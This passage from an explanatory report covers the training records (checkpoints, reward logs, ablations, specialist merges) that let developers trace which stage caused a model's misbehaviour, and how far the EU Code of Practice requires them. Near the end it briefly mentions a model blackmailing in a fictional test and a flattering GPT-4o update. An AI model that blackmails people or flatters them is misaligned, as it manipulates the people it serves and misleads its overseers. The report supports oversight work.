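| Checkpoints from each stage, specialist and merge | Which step changed the behavior? | 68 checkpoints for the largest K2-Horizon model |
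| Each version of the rewards, judges and environments | Did the scoring change before the behavior did? | No figure |
| Small ablation runs | Does one dataset or specialist matter? | 72.5 million tokens for the refactoring data; a few minutes for a K2-Horizon merge |
| A repeat of post-training | Does the result hold for the full model? | 13.3 days for the largest K2-Horizon model |

Storing checkpoints probably costs far less than repeating a large run. If all 68 checkpoints are as large as the final model, at 758 gigabytes each, they take up about 52 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Copies that let a team resume training exactly need more space. By comparison, Beam's RL used 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout.

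Even K2-Horizon's unusually open release does not provide a complete lineage for its training data. Its developers published the pretraining data, but for mid-training and post-training they offer programs that can regenerate the data. Because language models vary their answers, the new demonstrations would not be identical to the originals. An outsider could therefore test the general recipe but could not find the exact example from which the model learned a habit.

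Reward logs need more detail than a single score. The knowledge-work specialist's reward, which included penalties for faulty tool calls, rose from 58.9 to 80.2 percent. Without the penalties, its task score rose from 69.3 to 80.3 percent, so about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties. In some RL runs, the developers also updated the model while it was working on a task, so different versions could write different parts of one attempt. A log that records only one checkpoint per attempt could attribute part of the attempt to the wrong version.

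Keeping such records doesn't require a large company. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes runs on one or a few GPUs and links each number to a manifest, a file that identifies the run behind it. In one case, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when Verma used 500, which shows how a small test can identify the wrong cause.

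At the company that Ebrahimi and colleagues studied, full post-training runs follow a schedule. Between runs, researchers test a candidate dataset by fine-tuning an existing checkpoint on it. One such dataset, made up of refactoring data, was only 0.46 percent as large as the coding data from the preceding round. Testing a dataset this way takes little compute and shows whether it has an effect, but the effect may differ once the team mixes the dataset with the other training data in the next full run.

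Training specialists in parallel gives developers a better chance of locating a failure. K2-Horizon's developers could merge every combination of its five specialists, 32 including the original model, and test each one for the failure. The merges would take a few hours at most, although the tests would take longer. This would measure interactions between RL runs that would take a great deal of compute to separate if the runs had been sequential.

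One drawback of this method is that leaving out a specialist can change how much the others contribute. For most parameters, the K2-Horizon merge averages the changes from only those specialists that altered the parameter. If one specialist raised a parameter by 0.04 and another lowered it by 0.02, the merged change is 0.01. Without the second specialist, the merged change is 0.04, because the first specialist's contribution doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. The developers would also have to repeat SFT on any combination they wanted to compare with the finished model.

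### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules apply from August 2025 and are enforced from August 2026. The European Commission explains that the code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A separate Transparency chapter gives all providers a documentation form.

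Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies manage serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", both before and after release. The chapter does not prescribe a list of training stages, and companies choose when to run lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of computing, at a certain development stage, or when more people get access. A company could test every specialist model and every merged model, or choose fewer points and justify them.

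The chapter also recognizes why investigators need records made in advance. It warns that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. But its specific duties overlap only partly with the records in the table:

- Companies give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of the training method and data. Reviewing the training data is one suggested way to gather information about risks, but the chapter does not require the history of each example.
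- They describe how the model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to use AI to develop it further over the next six months.
- They keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its tests and its safety measures for at least ten years after release, and track key decisions about risk.

None of the chapter's ten commitments specifically requires a company to save a checkpoint from each stage, log changes to rewards or run ablations, though doing so could help the company justify its risk assessment.

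After a serious incident, a company must provide a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Those factors could include training, but the chapter does not specify how far back to look. A company might reasonably describe the user's request and the failed safeguard without investigating which training stage made the output likely. The company keeps the incident records for at least five years.

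Many alignment failures would not trigger this analysis. The incidents with reporting deadlines include deaths, serious harm to health and major disruption of infrastructure. Blackmail in a fictional test or a model's fondness for goblins would not normally qualify. Flattery could qualify if it seriously harmed someone's mental health. Further post-training that materially changes a model's behavior can also require a new risk assessment before release. But the company has to recognize that the change is material, and OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update generally looked good.

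Internal use receives less immediate outside scrutiny. The chapter's continuous risk assessment begins before release, but the company normally sends the full model report to the AI Office only when it puts the model on the market. By then, the company may have used the model for weeks to help develop its successor. The public may learn even less, because companies have to publish summaries of these reports only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.
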